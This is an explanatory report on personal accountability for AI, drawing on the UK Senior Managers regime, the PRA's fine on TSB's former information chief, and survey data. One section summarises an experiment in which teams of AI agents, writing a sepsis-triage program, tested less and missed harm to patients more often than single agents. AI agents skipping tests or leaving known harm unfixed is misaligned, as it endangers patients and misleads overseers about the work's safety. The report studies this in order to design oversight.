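| January to October 2024 | 1 opened into a senior manager | Ashurst |
| November 2024 to July 2025 | 7 opened into senior managers, including three chief executives | Ashurst |

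The FCA and PRA punished one senior manager in seven years under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), according to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*. They fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 in 2018. The FCA's *Enforcement data* lists fines on 18 individuals in the year to March 2026, but some of those cases were unrelated to the regime.

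The low numbers could mean that the regime made managers careful or that regulators seldom use it. Fines alone are unlikely to worry many managers. A manager who expected a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of paying £81,620, the fine in a case described below, would face an expected cost of about £82 a year. Losing a job or a reputation would be far worse. Punishment is also slow. Ashurst reports that the 101 FCA investigations of all kinds that closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted 62 months on average.

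The PRA regards the regime mainly as a tool for everyday supervision. After important meetings, it increasingly asks firms to name the manager responsible for dealing with each key risk, and about 70% of its supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Expecting a supervisor's call next month may make a manager more careful than fearing a fine in five years. A rule that made hospitals name an owner for each AI tool would have this effect only if someone regularly called the owners.

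### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

The closest case to a shared AI deployment involves the computer systems of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' technology. After a takeover bid from the Spanish bank Sabadell, TSB decided to move to a new platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, SABIS, would build and run. Carlos Abarca, who had been chief executive of the Spanish SABIS company, became TSB's chief information officer in October 2015. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes what happened next.

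Abarca was clearly the named owner. His statement of responsibilities included designing and managing the migration, and he was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS. The bank's risk register listed him as owner of the risk that the migration would make its services unstable. He knew the supplier from the inside, so he had the knowledge that Thompson wants in an overseer, though perhaps less of the independence.

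SABIS relied on 85 other companies, with which TSB had no contracts. In October 2017 a report to the board warned that TSB still couldn't understand the risks in SABIS's full service. Some services that had moved early, including mobile banking and cash machines, were having problems, but TSB didn't formally reassess whether SABIS could handle the rest.

In a letter to Abarca on April 5, 2018, SABIS said it was confident that the platform would be ready, although some tests remained. It had confirmations from three of the four subcontractors it considered critical. The fourth arrived on April 10, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its option of staying on a copy of Lloyds' system. Most of these assurances came with unfinished tasks or tests. A week later Abarca told the board, in a single paragraph, that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its confirmation. The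 board's papers did not include the letter.

TSB moved its customers to a new system over the weekend of April 20 to 22. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch services failed, and TSB could not practically return to the old system. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it.

The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and the bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. In April 2023, five years after the migration, the PRA fined Abarca personally £81,620. This was 15% of his annual income of £777,357, less a 30% discount because he agreed to settle. The PRA did not find that he had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly.

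The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised SABIS properly. He should have had SABIS's abilities reassessed after the early problems, obtained better evidence that SABIS and its subcontractors were ready, and questioned the letter before relying on it. The PRA described the assurances as, to some extent, "statements of good intention or expectation". Macfarlanes points out that the PRA found against Abarca directly, for the assurance he gave. It was less clear whether a senior manager could be liable for subordinates' failings.

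A hospital's named owner can learn from this that a supplier's assurance isn't enough. If the software firm writes that a new model version is safe, the owner should ask which tests it ran, how many summaries omitted an allergy, and which tests are unfinished. A good contract isn't enough either, since the PRA expected TSB's actual oversight to match the terms of its contracts.

But Abarca had options that an AI owner may lack. He could have pressed for a delay, as he had in 2017, and SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB. An AI owner at a hospital usually has no such ties to the AI company. The PRA punished Abarca for not asking for more, and that reasoning is much harder to apply to an owner who asks and gets no reply.

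The case also shows that naming an accountable person doesn't guarantee success, because TSB had recorded who owned the risk and the migration still failed. Naming Abarca did make it easier to establish who should have checked. He wasn't a moral crumple zone, taking the blame in the bank's place, since TSB's fine was nearly 600 times his. We can't tell from one failure how many other migrations went well because an accountable manager took more care.

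### Plans to simplify the regime

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) proposes reducing the UK regime's burden on firms without undermining its overall effect. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes the first changes, which took effect in April and July 2026, as little more than tweaks.

A bill introduced in May 2026 would go further. It would let regulators accept notice of some senior appointments instead of requiring firms to seek approval first. It would also remove the legal requirement for statements of responsibilities, though regulators could still demand them under their own rules. The bill was before the House of Lords in July.

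The statements matter because they record who agreed to do what. The PRA used Abarca's statement to establish his duties. If firms write fewer of them, future cases may begin with a dispute over who was responsible.

### Who answers for AI in British finance

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the FCA, found that 75% of firms already used AI and that a third of the uses came from third parties. According to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 84% of firms had an accountable person for their AI framework. For particular uses of AI, 72% said their executive leadership was accountable, and most firms reported three or more accountable people or bodies.

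The 84% figure is the share of firms with someone accountable for their whole AI framework, not the share with an owner for each deployment. That person may know little about the tool that summarizes loan applications. A firm can also name one person and still divide accountability. If the figures cover the same firms, at least a third had both an accountable person for the framework and three or more accountable people or bodies.

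According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the chief operating officer normally handles technology, the chief risk officer handles risk controls, and other senior managers answer for the AI used in their own areas. A head of lending probably couldn't escape responsibility by pointing to the other two. As in hospitals with several accountable bodies, the result could be useful double-checking or a volunteer's dilemma, in which each manager waits for another to act. The survey figures show who is responsible on paper, but they don't measure whether anyone monitors the tools better as a result.

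### An experiment with teams of AI agents

Researchers can control conditions much better with AI agents than with banks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. They repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models, running most arrangements about 30 times on each model.

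In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between them. Treating 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost $1,445 per patient on average. The researchers used the share of sepsis cases caught as the safety score.

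The teams' programs were less safe than the single agent's. The gap in scores was 59 percentage points with the model Mythos Preview, about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the other two models. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was harming patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it.

The researchers then tried different ways of organizing the team. In one, the project manager named a programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file. In another, the project manager wrote down what the whole system had to do to be safe. The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the ordinary team, averaged across models. The last column shows the gain that remains after adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

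| Arrangement | Gain in safety score | Gain left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

About three-quarters of the safety lead's gain disappears after the adjustment. This suggests the lead helped mainly by getting the team to test the program and act on the results. The document seems to have helped by making the programmers more cautious instead.

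Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Neither did telling programmers to report concerns to the project manager, who could read the files but not edit them. The safety lead had a clear task and the power to carry it out.

The other results are less consistent. The safety lead alone had uneven effects on two of the five models. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the lead did not consistently help without the document, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. Another AI model judged from the transcripts whether agents had run tests, noticed problems and fixed them. It had to quote evidence, but it was also given each program's final score beforehand, so hindsight could have influenced its judgments.

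These findings apply only weakly to people and firms. An AI agent largely follows the role in its instructions and has no career to protect, so it has less reason than a manager to hide a fault or refuse the job. The nine agents shared one workspace, and the lead could rewrite anyone's work, whereas the accountable person at a hospital can't rewrite the AI company's model. Each run also ended within a limited time, so nobody had to keep watching for years or replace a lead who left.

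Still, the team improved without anyone threatening the safety lead with a fine. Some of the benefit of naming an owner may therefore come from giving one party the task and the power to act, rather than from fear of penalties. The British evidence can't separate these effects, because banks got named managers and the threat of penalties at the same time. The experiment applies more directly to products made up of teams of agents. A software firm could make one agent check every summary for allergies, but the hospital would still need a person to answer to patients and regulators.

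### How personal accountability can backfire

An owner who fears blame may collect documents that prove diligence instead of looking for faults. Before TSB's migration, the board received a 972-page memo in which senior executives attested that their departments were ready. Their statements were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. The memo did not include SABIS's letter. More guidance could add to the problem, because Linklaters, a law firm, expects that firms would effectively have to treat any new guidelines on AI as rules.

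Fear may also lead people to conceal problems. This is hard to measure because successful concealment leaves no record. Firms must tell the PRA when they discipline a senior manager for breaking its conduct rules. They did so 16 times in about four and a half years, across roughly 7,850 senior management roles. The PRA calls this number modest, which could reflect good conduct, but also informal warnings and quiet departures. Some firms were nervous about hiring anyone with a bad comment on an official reference, which gives managers a reason to keep mistakes quiet. A hospital could reduce the risk of concealment by judging an owner on how quickly they report and act on faults, rather than on how many they find.

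Good candidates may refuse the post. When the regime began in 2016, lawyers and compliance experts described bankers avoiding senior roles or playing down their importance, according to Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in*. By 2020, most firms told the PRA that the regime had not stopped them from recruiting the people they needed. But some found it hard to attract outsiders from information technology and digital services, partly because those skills were in high demand. An AI owner might well come from those fields.

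Accountable managers might also reject useful tools. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who approves an AI tool that cuts decision time from a month to two days. The tool gives the same result as before in 95% of cases and fails badly in the other 5%. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that the manager isn't personally to blame, but it considers the question open. A manager who can't predict whether they would be blamed may reject the tool, which would protect some customers from its failures but make many others wait longer for a decision.

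### How to test named owners of AI

A trial in hospitals could answer the question more directly than another survey of bankers. Several hospital groups could randomly divide 126 AI tools into three sets of 42. Each tool in the first set would get a named owner with authority and staff time. The second set would get the same staff time but no named owner, and the third would stay as it is. Researchers would plant faults, such as test summaries with missing allergies, and record whether anyone acts within a week.

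Without the second set, the trial couldn't rule out that an owner's success came from the extra staff. If people acted on 40% of the faults in that set and 70% of those with a named owner, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some faults would have to start at the software firm or the AI company, with their consent, to test whether an owner inside a hospital can get another organization to act.
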